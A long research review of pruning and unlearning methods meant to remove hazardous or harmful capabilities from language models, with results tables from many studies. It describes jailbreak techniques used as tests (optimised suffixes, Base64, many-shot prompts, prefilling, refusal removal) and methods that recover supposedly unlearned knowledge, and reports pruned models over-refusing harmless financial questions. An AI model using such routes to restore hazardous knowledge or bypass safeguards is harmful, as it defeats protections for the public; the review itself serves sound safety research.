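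The ranking evidently did not pick out the neurons DistilGPT2 most needed for labelling names. One possible reason is that only 1% of its strongly responsive neurons were in the input layer. Targeted pruning therefore left that layer almost untouched, while random pruning would have removed about half of it and disrupted every later layer. In DistilBERT, where targeted pruning was very destructive, 12% of the strongly responsive neurons were in the input layer.

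The last column is also hard to explain by recovery alone. By the eighth epoch, the targeted model was well above its original score, so at least some of its gain must have been new learning. The original model had not finished learning the task.

The evidence supports a narrower claim. A small model that has lost half its neurons can still acquire a concept when someone trains it on that concept again, and it may use different neurons to do so. This matters for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain, but it doesn't show that pruning only hid the concept.

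### Skills spread over shared neurons

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, built a task on which new learning is much easier to rule out. Each input is a string of zeros and ones. The first few digits specify which positions in the rest to check, and the network must output whether the number of ones there is odd or even. A basic skill covers three positions, and a combined skill covers the nine positions of three basic skills. The networks learned two families of these skills, with no positions in common.

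Combined skills are extremely hard to learn without training on the basic skills that make them up. In a larger version of the puzzle, with 16 positions, none of 40 networks trained only on the combined skill learned it within two billion examples. When the training also included the basic skills, 27 of 40 did. So if a pruned network regains a combined skill after brief training on that skill alone, it has probably kept some of the underlying mechanism.

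The aim was to keep one combined skill and lose the other. Michaud and colleagues scored each neuron by how much the error on the wanted skill changed when they deleted it:

s = |average error with the neuron − average error without it|

The researchers deleted the lowest-scoring neurons first, then allowed 1,000 steps of training, which they judged too few to learn a combined skill from scratch. When they pruned as much as they could while preserving the wanted skill, the unwanted skill could not be recovered in some networks but partly came back in others. The networks differed only in their size and random starting weights, so the same procedure can remove a skill from one network and only hide it in another. Some neurons mattered to skills in both families, so deletion could not always separate the two.

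Michaud and colleagues got a cleaner result by reorganising the network before cutting it. They trained it further on the wanted skill alone while adding a penalty to the error:

R = Σ √(Σ w²)

The inner sum is over all the weights attached to one neuron, and the outer sum is over the neurons. Shrinking whole neurons to zero is the easiest way to lower the penalty, so training keeps the neurons that the wanted skill needs and shrinks the others toward zero. After this training, the researchers could prune more heavily without harming the wanted skill, and the unwanted skill did not return at any level of pruning. This looks like removal by the standard used here, but the networks had at most a few hundred neurons and the two skills had no positions in common.

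Their experiment on a real language model was less encouraging. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B to specialise it in Python, choosing what to delete by its estimated effect on predicting Python code, and then trained it on more Python. Targeted pruning did better than random pruning at first, but the advantage disappeared with training. In one pair of runs, the randomly pruned model's error was 1.301 by the time the targeted model had returned to the original error of about 1.3.

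Pochinkov and Schoots measured their models straight after pruning, so this result doesn't contradict the gap they found. It suggests that much of the benefit of choosing neurons carefully could be temporary. But the comparison is weakened by the fact that Michaud and colleagues also pruned entries of the hidden state, whose estimated effects barely correlated with their true effects (0.05, against 0.80 for neurons). Their "targeted" pruning of the hidden state may therefore have been close to random. They also measured performance only on Python, so they don't know which other skills the pruned models had lost.

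### Blocking or deleting experts

Some large models already have parts that someone could delete whole. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x),

where x is the token's hidden state, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives it, and the sum covers only the chosen experts. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 256 experts in each layer and its router picks eight of them for each token.

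The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are only partly specialised. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) found that experts in one Qwen model specialise in narrow subfields, but that neighbouring subfields overlap. Models also differ in how much they depend on any single expert. In *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), blocking a leading expert in Qwen1.5-MoE lowered a score for recalling geographical facts only from 0.85 to 0.84, while blocking a critical expert in OLMoE cut recall by 30%. Qwen1.5-MoE has more ways to compensate for a blocked expert because it has more layers and some experts that process every token.

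*GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that standard unlearning methods often change the router so that it sends hazardous questions away from the experts that hold the answers, leaving those experts largely intact. Changing the router is easier than changing the experts because one small table of weights controls access to all of them. This also disrupts the routing of harmless questions. On material the models were meant to keep, the overlap between the experts chosen before and after unlearning fell as low as 0.21, where 1 would mean identical choices.

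To check for surviving knowledge, Zhu and colleagues overrode the new router and sent the questions to their original experts. Accuracy on WMDP rose from 26%, about what guessing would give, to 37%. *SEUF* (2024) had proposed unlearning only in the single most relevant expert and discouraging the router from changing, but accuracy with that method still rose from 25% to 33% in the same test. When Zhu and colleagues restricted the router's updates much more strictly, so that unlearning had to change the experts themselves, accuracy rose only from 24% to 27%. The test retrains nothing, so these increases must come from knowledge already in the model. A small increase doesn't show as clearly that the knowledge is gone, because damaged experts might still relearn it quickly.

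Deleting an expert closes off the detour, but this helps only if the knowledge is inside that expert. A developer can arrange this by training a model from the start so that a skill sits in one removable part. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead moved knowledge within three models that were already trained. In each layer, they copied the eight experts whose use on hazardous text most exceeded their use on general text, and weakened the originals. They then continued training so that hazardous text changed only the copies and general text changed only the original experts. During this training, the router learned to send hazardous text to the copies, which they then deleted.

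In Intern-S2, deleting the copies lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions from 79.4% to 64.3%. As a control, deleting the same number of original experts at random left the score at 78.9%. Both deletions had almost the same effect on MMLU. So the copies did hold hazardous knowledge, but the model still scored far above chance without them.

To deal with the remainder, Jin and colleagues applied RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles the model's hidden states when it processes hazardous text. They then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of general instructions, with the life-science material removed. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions.

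| Treatment | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| RMU only, then fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| Experts deleted, RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Experts deleted, RMU, then fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |

After RMU alone, fine-tuning restored 76% to 95% of what the models had lost, even though the training data contained no life science. With the experts deleted as well, it restored 49% to 65%. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the final scores are within 0.3 points of those from deletion alone. The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning undid RMU's scrambling but left the effect of the deletion in place. In Gemma 4, some of RMU's effect seems to have lasted too.

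Jin and colleagues report a better headline result, in which their public version of Qwen3.5 rises only from 32.4% to 42.8% after fine-tuning. But they fine-tuned that model with the hazardous experts still attached, so those experts absorbed many of the relevant changes, and then deleted them. A developer can do that before release. Someone who downloads the finished model doesn't have the deleted experts and would have to fine-tune what is left, so the 63.0% in the table is the more relevant figure for an open-weight model.

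The deletion also removed harmless knowledge, much as Python had been hard to separate from other code. On MMLU's biology and health subjects, Intern-S2 scored 68.2% after deletion and RMU, compared with 85.8% after RMU alone. On all other subjects, the two versions' scores were only a point apart.

The test did not include fine-tuning on biology, which someone trying to restore the hazardous knowledge would do. Jin and colleagues also did not compare the pruned model with one never trained on that knowledge, so it remains unclear how much of the lasting loss came from removing the knowledge rather than hiding it.

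## Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

A single neuron can have thousands of weights and serve several skills, so deleting individual weights is a more precise way to remove a behaviour than deleting whole neurons. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, used this approach to find the weights that chatbots rely on to write harmful answers. Setting about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights to zero prevented most such answers. In a model with eight billion weights, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights.

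### Scoring a single weight

The method, B-TAP (Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning), starts from a harmful request and a harmful answer to it. The loss on that answer is L = −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the answer after reading the request. A higher loss therefore means a less likely answer. The gradient ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight W increases. Each weight's score is

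I = W · ∂L/∂W,

averaged over several hundred requests and answers.

Setting W to zero changes it by −W, so the loss changes by roughly −W · ∂L/∂W, which is −I. If I is negative, the weight was helping to produce the harmful answer, and deleting it should make that answer less likely. If I is positive, the weight was suppressing the answer. Many pruning methods ignore the sign because they are only meant to measure how much a weight matters. Here, ignoring it would group weights that suppress harmful answers with weights that help produce them.

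Some of the weights that help a model write malware also help it write ordinary programs. B-TAP therefore scores every weight a second time, on everyday instructions and answers. It ignores the sign of these second scores, since a large effect in either direction is a reason to keep the weight. It then deletes the weights with the most negative scores on harmful answers, except for any that rank high on everyday answers.

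For example, suppose a network has five weights. The method lists the three weights with the most negative harmful scores and protects the two weights that matter most to everyday answers.

| Weight | W | ∂L/∂W, harmful answers | I | Size of score, everyday answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.40 | 0.02 | deleted |
| B | −0.9 | 0.4 | −0.36 | 0.50 | protected |
| C | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.21 | 0.03 | deleted |
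| D | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.40 | 0.04 | kept |
| E | 1.2 | 0.01 | +0.01 | 0.30 | protected |

A, B and C are on the harmful list, but B is protected, so the method deletes A and C. The loss should rise by 0.40 + 0.21 = 0.61, which makes the harmful answer about 54% as likely as before (e^−0.61). If the method had ignored the signs, the harmful list would have been A, B and D, and it would have deleted A and D. Their effects cancel, so the harmful answer would have been as likely as before.

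These scores are only linear estimates, and they treat each weight as if the others stayed fixed. Orgad and colleagues used them to choose which weights to prune, then measured how the pruned model behaved.

### Harmful answers before and after

They tested three chat models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. To get harmful answers for scoring, they disabled each model's refusals and gave it 412 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They used another 100 requests to decide how many weights to delete. The main tests used requests from a different collection, HEx-PHI, in five categories: adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation. An automated classifier called StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 to 1, with high scores only for answers that complied and offered specific, relevant help.

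Chat models refuse most harmful requests when someone asks directly, so the researchers used jailbreaks. The table gives the average harmfulness score before and after pruning. A dash means that the attack did not work on the original model or that the researchers did not pursue it.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised string of text added to the request | 0.281 → 0.002 | – | – |
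| Translated request with a jailbreak prompt | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Request in Base64 code | – | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
| Hundreds of examples in the prompt | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless instructions | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

Pruning helped in every case, but by very different amounts. The last row matters most for open-weight models because people routinely fine-tune them for harmless purposes. Such fine-tuning weakens the safety training of ordinary chat models, and after it the pruned Qwen2.5-32B was only about a third less harmful than the unpruned one.

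In the hardest test, the researchers combined two attacks, editing the model's weights to remove its refusals and writing the first words of its reply (prefilling). On the HEx-PHI requests, pruning lowered Llama's harmfulness score from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. Pruning worked much better against the same attack on the AdvBench requests that the researchers had set aside for choosing settings. There, the best settings cut harmfulness by 82% to 95% while lowering scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, by no more than five percentage points. Picking the best of many settings inflates the AdvBench figures, and the weights selected for pruning may also fit AdvBench's style of request more closely than others.

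Two controls confirm that the choice of weights matters. When Orgad and colleagues deleted the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size, neither harmfulness nor general ability changed. When they kept the top-ranked weights and deleted the next group down the list, harmfulness fell less than it did when they deleted the top-ranked weights, and the difference was largest under the hardest attack.

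### How far the mechanism is shared

To test whether different harms rely on the same weights, the researchers scored weights on one type of harmful answer and tested the pruned model on another. They first removed requests that belonged to both types, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. Pruning the weights found from malware answers made the models much less likely to produce hate speech, adult content or instructions for physical harm, and the other categories gave similar results. The lists of weights for different harms consistently overlapped with each other but hardly at all with a list made from trivia questions.

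But the shared weights are spread across many layers. Orgad and colleagues tested whether pruning only a short run of consecutive layers would have the full effect. For refusal, they found such a run, five to seven layers long, in every model. For harmful answers, the shortest run that worked in Llama covered half its layers, and in the Qwen models even half was not enough. Pruning therefore seems to damage the production of harmful text at many points in the network.

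The mechanism also doesn't cover every kind of bad behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad advice, such as reckless medical tips, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. Pruning weights selected by their scores on the bad advice considerably reduced this spread to unrelated questions, although the model still learned to give the bad advice. Pruning the weights for harmful answers reduced the spread only occasionally. Complying with harmful requests and volunteering harmful suggestions therefore appear to rely on partly different weights.

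### Safety training makes the weights easier to separate

Orgad and colleagues compared chat models with the pretrained models they came from. They tried many pruning settings and recorded the largest reduction in harmfulness among those that lowered the TriviaQA score by at most five percentage points. Under a prefilling attack, the reduction was 47.5% for pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and 92.2% for the chat version. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 18.3% and 65.5%. The Qwen models barely differed (93.5% and 96.3% for the 14-billion-weight pair), perhaps because their pretraining data already included examples of refusal. Even before pruning, the pretrained 14-billion-weight model refused or gave a warning in 48% of its replies.

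The results for OLMo-3-7B are more detailed because its developers published versions from each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimisation trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the largest cut in harmfulness under the same five-point limit. The researchers removed refusals only from the chat versions.

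| Training stage | Prefilling | Prefilling with refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial pretraining | 37.1% | – |
| Mid-training | 46.4% | – |
| Long-context training | 70.4% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

With prefilling alone, pruning reduced harmful answers more at each successive training stage. But much of the effect after supervised fine-tuning came from refusals, which rose from 46% to 96% of replies when the researchers pruned that version. Pruning had far less effect once they removed refusals. It damaged the model's ability to write the harmful answer only from the preference stage onwards.

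Safety training apparently gathers the weights that matter for harmful answers into a smaller and more separate group. Orgad and colleagues say it would take a controlled training experiment to show whether preference training itself is the cause, since each training stage also changes other things. Model size also matters, as they could not separate harmful answers from general ability in the Qwen2.5 chat model with 1.5 billion weights, and in the one with 7 billion they could do so only by considerably reducing that ability.

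### What the pruned models still knew

Deleting so few weights probably did not erase a model's knowledge of malware, poisons and fraud. At 16 bits each, 80,000 weights take up 160 kilobytes of a model that is about 16 gigabytes. The overlap between categories also suggests that the knowledge remains. Malware and hate speech have few facts in common, so the weights they share probably contribute something other than stored facts.

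Orgad and colleagues tested this by asking pruned models to judge whether requests were harmful and to explain why. They had to supply the opening words of the reply, because the pruned models refused almost anything that mentioned harm. Without those opening words, the pruned Qwen2.5-14B refused 99% of requests for an explanation, up from 1% before pruning.

| Measure, with opening words supplied | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
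|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Harmful requests correctly flagged | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |

The models could no longer write the dangerous answer, but they could still explain fairly well why a request was dangerous. The researchers describe recognition of harm as largely intact too, but the last row shows that Llama wrongly flagged almost a third of harmless requests after pruning. Part of its perfect score on harmful requests may therefore come from a greater tendency to flag any request.

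Explaining why a botnet is harmful is also much easier than building one, so fine-tuning is a more direct test of whether the practical knowledge survived. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned pruned and unpruned models on 30 harmful examples and then gave them the HEx-PHI requests. Much of the pruned models' harmfulness came back, as measured by StrongREJECT.

Some of the restored answers had little substance. When the researchers asked for a tool that writes fake business reviews, the unpruned Llama listed the tool's features in detail, while the pruned one only named the tool and described it in a sentence. StrongREJECT still scored the pruned model's answer 0.81, compared with 0.95 for the unpruned model's. In another test, the researchers asked for a poem praising a genocide. The pruned model wrote one condemning it, but StrongREJECT rated that poem more harmful than the unpruned model's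 poem of praise.

Because of such errors, the researchers asked a second language model to rate how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions, from 1 to 10. The median rating for the unpruned models was 9. The pruned models scored lower, with many more answers between 1 and 4, though some of their answers were still useful.

Those useful answers must have drawn on knowledge that survived the pruning. Thirty examples can teach a model to comply and show it what a harmful answer looks like, but they can't supply the details needed to answer many different requests. The capability was therefore at least partly disconnected rather than absent. Extra refusals also blocked some answers, but the harmful answers were still weaker when the researchers removed the refusals, so refusal can't explain the whole effect.

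The answers that stayed empty are harder to interpret. The pruning may have destroyed some of the model's ability to assemble a usable answer, or 30 examples may have been too few to restore access to it. A longer fine-tuning run would help decide between these explanations.

### Why hazardous facts are a harder target

In a control experiment, Orgad and colleagues applied the same method to factual knowledge. Deleting the weights behind factual answers also affected other behaviours, including writing harmful answers. They suggest that factual recall depends on basic language-processing weights that many tasks share. They note that they tested only a few abilities and that others may be separable.

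The contrast fits a hypothesis in *ToxScreen* (2026), which looks for hidden harmful behaviour in language models. It proposes that general abilities are spread redundantly across a network, while behaviours learned through narrow fine-tuning are in small, local circuits. Its own pruning results support this less clearly, because one method that reduced successful attacks to about 2% also left accuracy on the MMLU exam at about 30%, not far above guessing.

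Hazardous knowledge of the kind WMDP tests consists of facts, which a model probably stores much as it stores harmless ones. B-TAP targets weights that make a harmful *answer* more likely, and these weights have little to do with factual recall. Pruning them lowered TriviaQA accuracy only from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in Qwen2.5-14B, so there is little reason to expect the pruned models to have lost their knowledge of virology. Someone who asks about a pathogen in a harmless-sounding way may still get a correct answer, unless pruning has made the model refuse to discuss the subject.

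A developer could score weights directly on hazardous facts, but the factual control suggests that pruning by those scores would damage much else. But the control covered general knowledge, and a narrow field such as virology might be easier to separate than factual knowledge in general.

### What the pruning costs

The pruned models were also more cautious with legitimate questions. Orgad and colleagues wrote harmless requests for financial advice, a subject where models also learn to refuse some requests, such as help with insider trading. Llama's refusal rate on the harmless requests rose from 2.3% to 70.1% after pruning. The Qwen models still answered most of the time, but the smaller one apologised first in 73% of replies and the larger one in 46%.

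Llama also followed instructions less well, and its average on a set of standard reasoning tests fell from 63% to 58%. This loss is modest, but standard tests would not have shown the far greater damage to financial advice. Orgad and colleagues present their pruning as a way to study how models produce harmful text, and say it is not ready for deployment as a defence.

*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about a similar idea. It adapts the Wanda score to count only the inputs that occur while the model writes its reply. This needs no gradients, so it runs on modest hardware. The paper reports large reductions in unsafe answers with little loss of ability, and recommends the method for small devices. Orgad and colleagues also found a reduction in unsafe answers before they fine-tuned their models, so such a reduction can't establish that the underlying capability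 is gone.

### Later tests of the method

Orgad's group has since applied B-TAP to sycophancy, a model's tendency to accept a user's false claims. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026), Shapira, Cheng and Orgad deleted 1,000 weights from each of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models then accepted false claims less often, including on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, and did about as well as before on general tests. Deleting random weights of similar size also left general performance largely unchanged.

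The models also became worse at accepting correct information from reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues had not included examples of that ability among the behaviours to protect. When they repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the sycophancy selection with different samples. As with financial advice, B-TAP can protect only the abilities that its everyday examples use, so a related useful skill can get worse without the usual benchmarks showing it.

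Results from an independent group, reported in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, 2026), raise doubts about whether a behaviour has one identifiable set of weights. The group wanted to stop models from lying when instructed to, and compared two ways of choosing weights, both based on a weight's size and the activity of its inputs. The first took weights that ranked high when the model was told to lie but not when it was told to be truthful, a set difference like the one in B-TAP. The second ranked weights by how much more active their inputs were under the instruction to lie.

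The two methods chose almost entirely different weights (their overlap was at most 0.04, where 1 means identical sets), yet both made the models more honest. Across five models, the average rate of honest answers on one benchmark was 63.0% without editing, 76.6% with the set difference and 84.9% with the graded ranking. If two nearly separate groups of weights can each change the same behaviour, finding one of them doesn't mean you have found everything that supports the behaviour. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues suggest that their edit may bypass the lying behaviour without removing it.

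Neither study repeats the original experiment on harmful answers, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. But Orgad has published a pruned Qwen2.5-14B on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, so other researchers can fine-tune it for longer and see how much of the missing substance returns.

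## Unlearning hazardous knowledge and getting it back

Orgad and colleagues found that factual knowledge is a poor target for pruning. Unlearning methods instead target facts through training, which adjusts the network's weights until the model does badly on hazardous text. In 2024, the best-known method cut scores on WMDP almost to the level of guessing. Within about six months, two research groups had restored much of the lost performance using text that did not contain the answers.

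### Three ways to write the forget loss

Most unlearning methods minimise the same kind of sum, which Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write as

ℓ_f(θ) + λ ℓ_r(θ).

Here θ is the full set of weights. The forget loss ℓ_f falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, the retain loss ℓ_r falls as it gets better on the retain set, and λ balances the two. The methods differ mainly in how they define ℓ_f.

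Gradient ascent uses ℓ_f = log p, averaged over all the words of a forget-set text, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next word. Minimizing this reverses ordinary training, which raises log p. The method's weakness is that log p has no lowest value. The push on a word's score is also proportional to 1 − p, so it is strongest for words the model can no longer predict. A word at 0.1% receives a push ten times as strong as a word at 90%. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) note in *BLADE* that gradient ascent often diverges and leaves the model unable to write coherent text.

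*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a method of the same name, usually shortened to NPO, to prevent this collapse. It starts from direct preference optimisation and drops the better answer from each pair, which leaves only an answer to avoid. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) gives the loss as

ℓ_f = (2/β) log(1 + r^β),

where r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, and β is a constant. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods agree. With β = 1, the multiplier drops to 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 at a hundredth. The push fades but never quite stops.

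Both of those methods train on the model's outputs. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) trains on its hidden states, with

ℓ_f = ‖h(x) − c·u‖² on forget-set text and ℓ_r = ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² on retain-set text.

Here, h(x) is the treated model's hidden state at one chosen layer for text x, h₀(x) is the original model's, u is a fixed random direction, and c is a large number. After training, hazardous text produces hidden states close to noise at that layer, while other text produces nearly the same hidden states as before.

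### The first results on WMDP

Li and colleagues developed the method alongside the benchmark. An early form, called CUT, used a calculated direction instead of a random one. They took the hidden state for a prompt telling the model it was a novice at some topic and subtracted the hidden state for a prompt telling it that it was an expert. The table gives their results before and after CUT, as percentage scores. Guessing would give 25%.

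| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 → 29.3 | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3 → 30.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

The public RMU version of Zephyr has very similar scores. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) measured 29.9% on the biology questions, down from 64.4%, and 57.1% on MMLU, down from 58.1%. Three older unlearning methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr left biology scores between 45% and 60% and reduced general knowledge more than RMU did. RMU became a standard point of comparison, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* still used it as one in November 2026.

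Zephyr's overall MMLU score changed little, and it kept its college biology and computer science, but its scores on the virology and computer security questions fell sharply. Li and colleagues had used Wikipedia text as the retain set, so the training didn't specify which parts of virology to keep. They had also collected retain sets closer to the hazardous topics, but found that CUT worked better without them because training on related material risked teaching the hazardous knowledge back. This was an early hint that the knowledge could easily return.

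Li and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge. They trained simple linear readouts on the hidden states of every layer, and these did only slightly better than guessing. They then ran GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model comply when added to a prompt. On two test questions, GCG made the original Yi-34B comply in fewer than 50 steps, but the model treated with CUT still produced gibberish after 2,500. They concluded that CUT did more than mask the information.

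### Recovery from text without the answers

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) retrained unlearned models on material that did not contain the answers. For WMDP, they gathered public articles on the general subjects of 15 questions, had GPT write background paragraphs from them, and checked that no paragraph answered a test question. They removed the multiple-choice options from 70 WMDP questions so that the model had to write its own answers, which GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10.

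The average score was 1.27 after gradient ascent, then rose to 6.2 after fine-tuning on the background paragraphs. In a second set of runs, the researchers unlearned through small add-on weights instead of changing the whole network. The untreated Zephyr scored 5.92, NPO lowered that to 1.0, and the same kind of benign fine-tuning raised it to 5.08, a recovery fraction of 83%. Two versions of gradient ascent gave almost the same fraction.

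Part of the rise may come from restored fluency. The unlearned models often produced broken text, and a judge will score a readable, relevant reply above fragments even if some of its facts are wrong. But Hu and colleagues also ran tests with a single right answer. They trained a model on Harry Potter material, made it unlearn that material, and retrained it on excerpts with every sentence naming Hermione Granger removed. The model could then name her again. On this test and a similar one with TOFU's invented authors, models recovered the missing name or title more than 70% of the time after light unlearning. Longer unlearning made recovery harder.

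Łucki and colleagues tested RMU and NPO on WMDP. For comparison, they also tested a copy of Zephyr that they had trained only to refuse hazardous questions, which isn't meant to remove knowledge. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%.

| Recovery method | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
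| Removing one direction per layer from the hidden states | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Adding an optimised prefix to the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

Ten examples restored 92% of the performance lost to RMU, 66% of that lost to NPO and 80% of that lost to refusal training. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered fully. RMU had the best scores after unlearning but was easier to undo than plain refusal. NPO was the hardest to undo in every row, but it damaged general knowledge more than RMU did, lowering MMLU to 52.1%.

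The ten "unrelated" examples contained no hazardous material, but they were close to the hazardous topics because they came from the retain set, which covers subjects such as general biology. Łucki and colleagues also fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, which overlaps even less with those topics.

The last three rows involve no retraining. Neither deleting weights nor subtracting one direction from each layer's hidden states can add facts to a network. So the RMU model's weights must still have contained nearly all of the knowledge, since removing the directions brought the score back to the original level.

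This also explains why Li and colleagues' two searches found nothing. A linear readout can detect only what the hidden states contain, and an RMU model turns hazardous text into noise partway through the network. The later layers still have the weights to work out the answer, but they never get the input they need. GCG failed because the noise also disrupts the standard version of the search. Łucki and colleagues changed it to look for a prefix that stops the model from recognising the text as hazardous, and the score rose to 53.9%.

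Multiple-choice scores can overstate how useful the recovered knowledge is. With some of the best prefixes, the RMU model picked the right option but could not hold a conversation, and with others it talked fluently but was often wrong. Hu and colleagues also found that benign fine-tuning easily restored an RMU model's multiple-choice answers but not its ability to complete sentences. These results are good evidence that the information survived but weaker evidence that someone could use it after so little effort.

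### Why so few examples can be enough

Zephyr's rise from 29.9% to 61.6% is about 400 more correct answers on a test of 1,273 questions. The ten texts contain none of those answers, so the model can't have learned them there, but training on the texts could have undone a change that blocked all 400 at once.

RMU pushes the hidden states for every hazardous text toward the same random direction, so a single correction repairs them all. Similarly, in Palit and colleagues' model, a common shift made a whole group of facts unreadable but left each fact intact. General biology text probably triggers some of the same push, because the treated models did badly on ordinary virology. Fine-tuning on such text then trains the network to reduce the push, which also improves its answers to hazardous questions because they depend on the same few weights. If the facts had been erased, fine-tuning would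 have had to restore each one separately.

Output-based methods such as gradient ascent and NPO have a different weakness. They lower the probability of each word given the words before it, but Hu and colleagues argue that this need not break the association between one part of a text and another. To test this, they trained a model to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared several times, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. They then retrained it on the lists cut off at "Anthony", so that "Mark" never appeared. The table shows how often the model produced the pair again, depending on how many times it had appeared in the original lists.

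| Retraining | Once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| Medium | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| Heavy | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Items come back together only when they are strongly linked. Recovery also depended on the retraining text. English text ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back every time, while lists of women's names did so 20% of the time and gibberish 9%. Real knowledge of a field such as virology contains many strong links, so it should behave more like the pair that appeared seven times than the pair that appeared once.

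Benign retraining can therefore show that knowledge was hidden, but not that it was removed. If the knowledge doesn't return, it may be gone, or the chosen text may have been too unrelated to the subject to bring it back. Deeb and Roger partly address this problem by retraining on some facts from the forget set and testing on others.

### Making relearning slower

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, which reviews work up to mid-2026 and focuses on training-based methods, found no family of methods that matches a model retrained without the forget set. Still, researchers have made unlearning considerably harder to undo. Some do this by changing the shape of the loss around the finished model, so that recovering the knowledge takes more fine-tuning.

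Fan and colleagues do this with sharpness-aware minimisation. Ordinary unlearning can stop at weights where the model does badly on hazardous text but where a small nudge would make it do well again. They therefore minimise the worst forget loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ) ] + λ ℓ_r(θ).

The term δ stands for a change someone might make by fine-tuning the model. For small ρ, the inner maximum is approximately ℓ_f(θ) + ρ‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖, so in practice the method adds a penalty on the slope of the forget loss.

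They tested it on Zephyr with the WMDP biology questions, retraining the model on samples from the forget set itself. The table shows their scores converted to accuracy, so lower is better.

| Method | Before relearning | 20 samples | 40 samples | 60 samples | 20 samples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO, sharpness-aware | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% |

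After fine-tuning on 60 samples, plain NPO was almost back to the original model's accuracy of about 64%, while the sharpness-aware model had regained roughly three-quarters of what it had lost. Four related smoothing methods ended between 57% and 60%. The sharpness-aware model also resisted adversarial prompts and retraining on unrelated text better than plain NPO. None of these attacks was adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defence. The sharpness-aware model's recovery is not surprising, because the method protects only a small neighbourhood around the unlearned weights, and fine-tuning can move the weights outside it. Unlearning had also reduced the two models' MMLU scores to 44% and 42%, compared with about 58% for the original.

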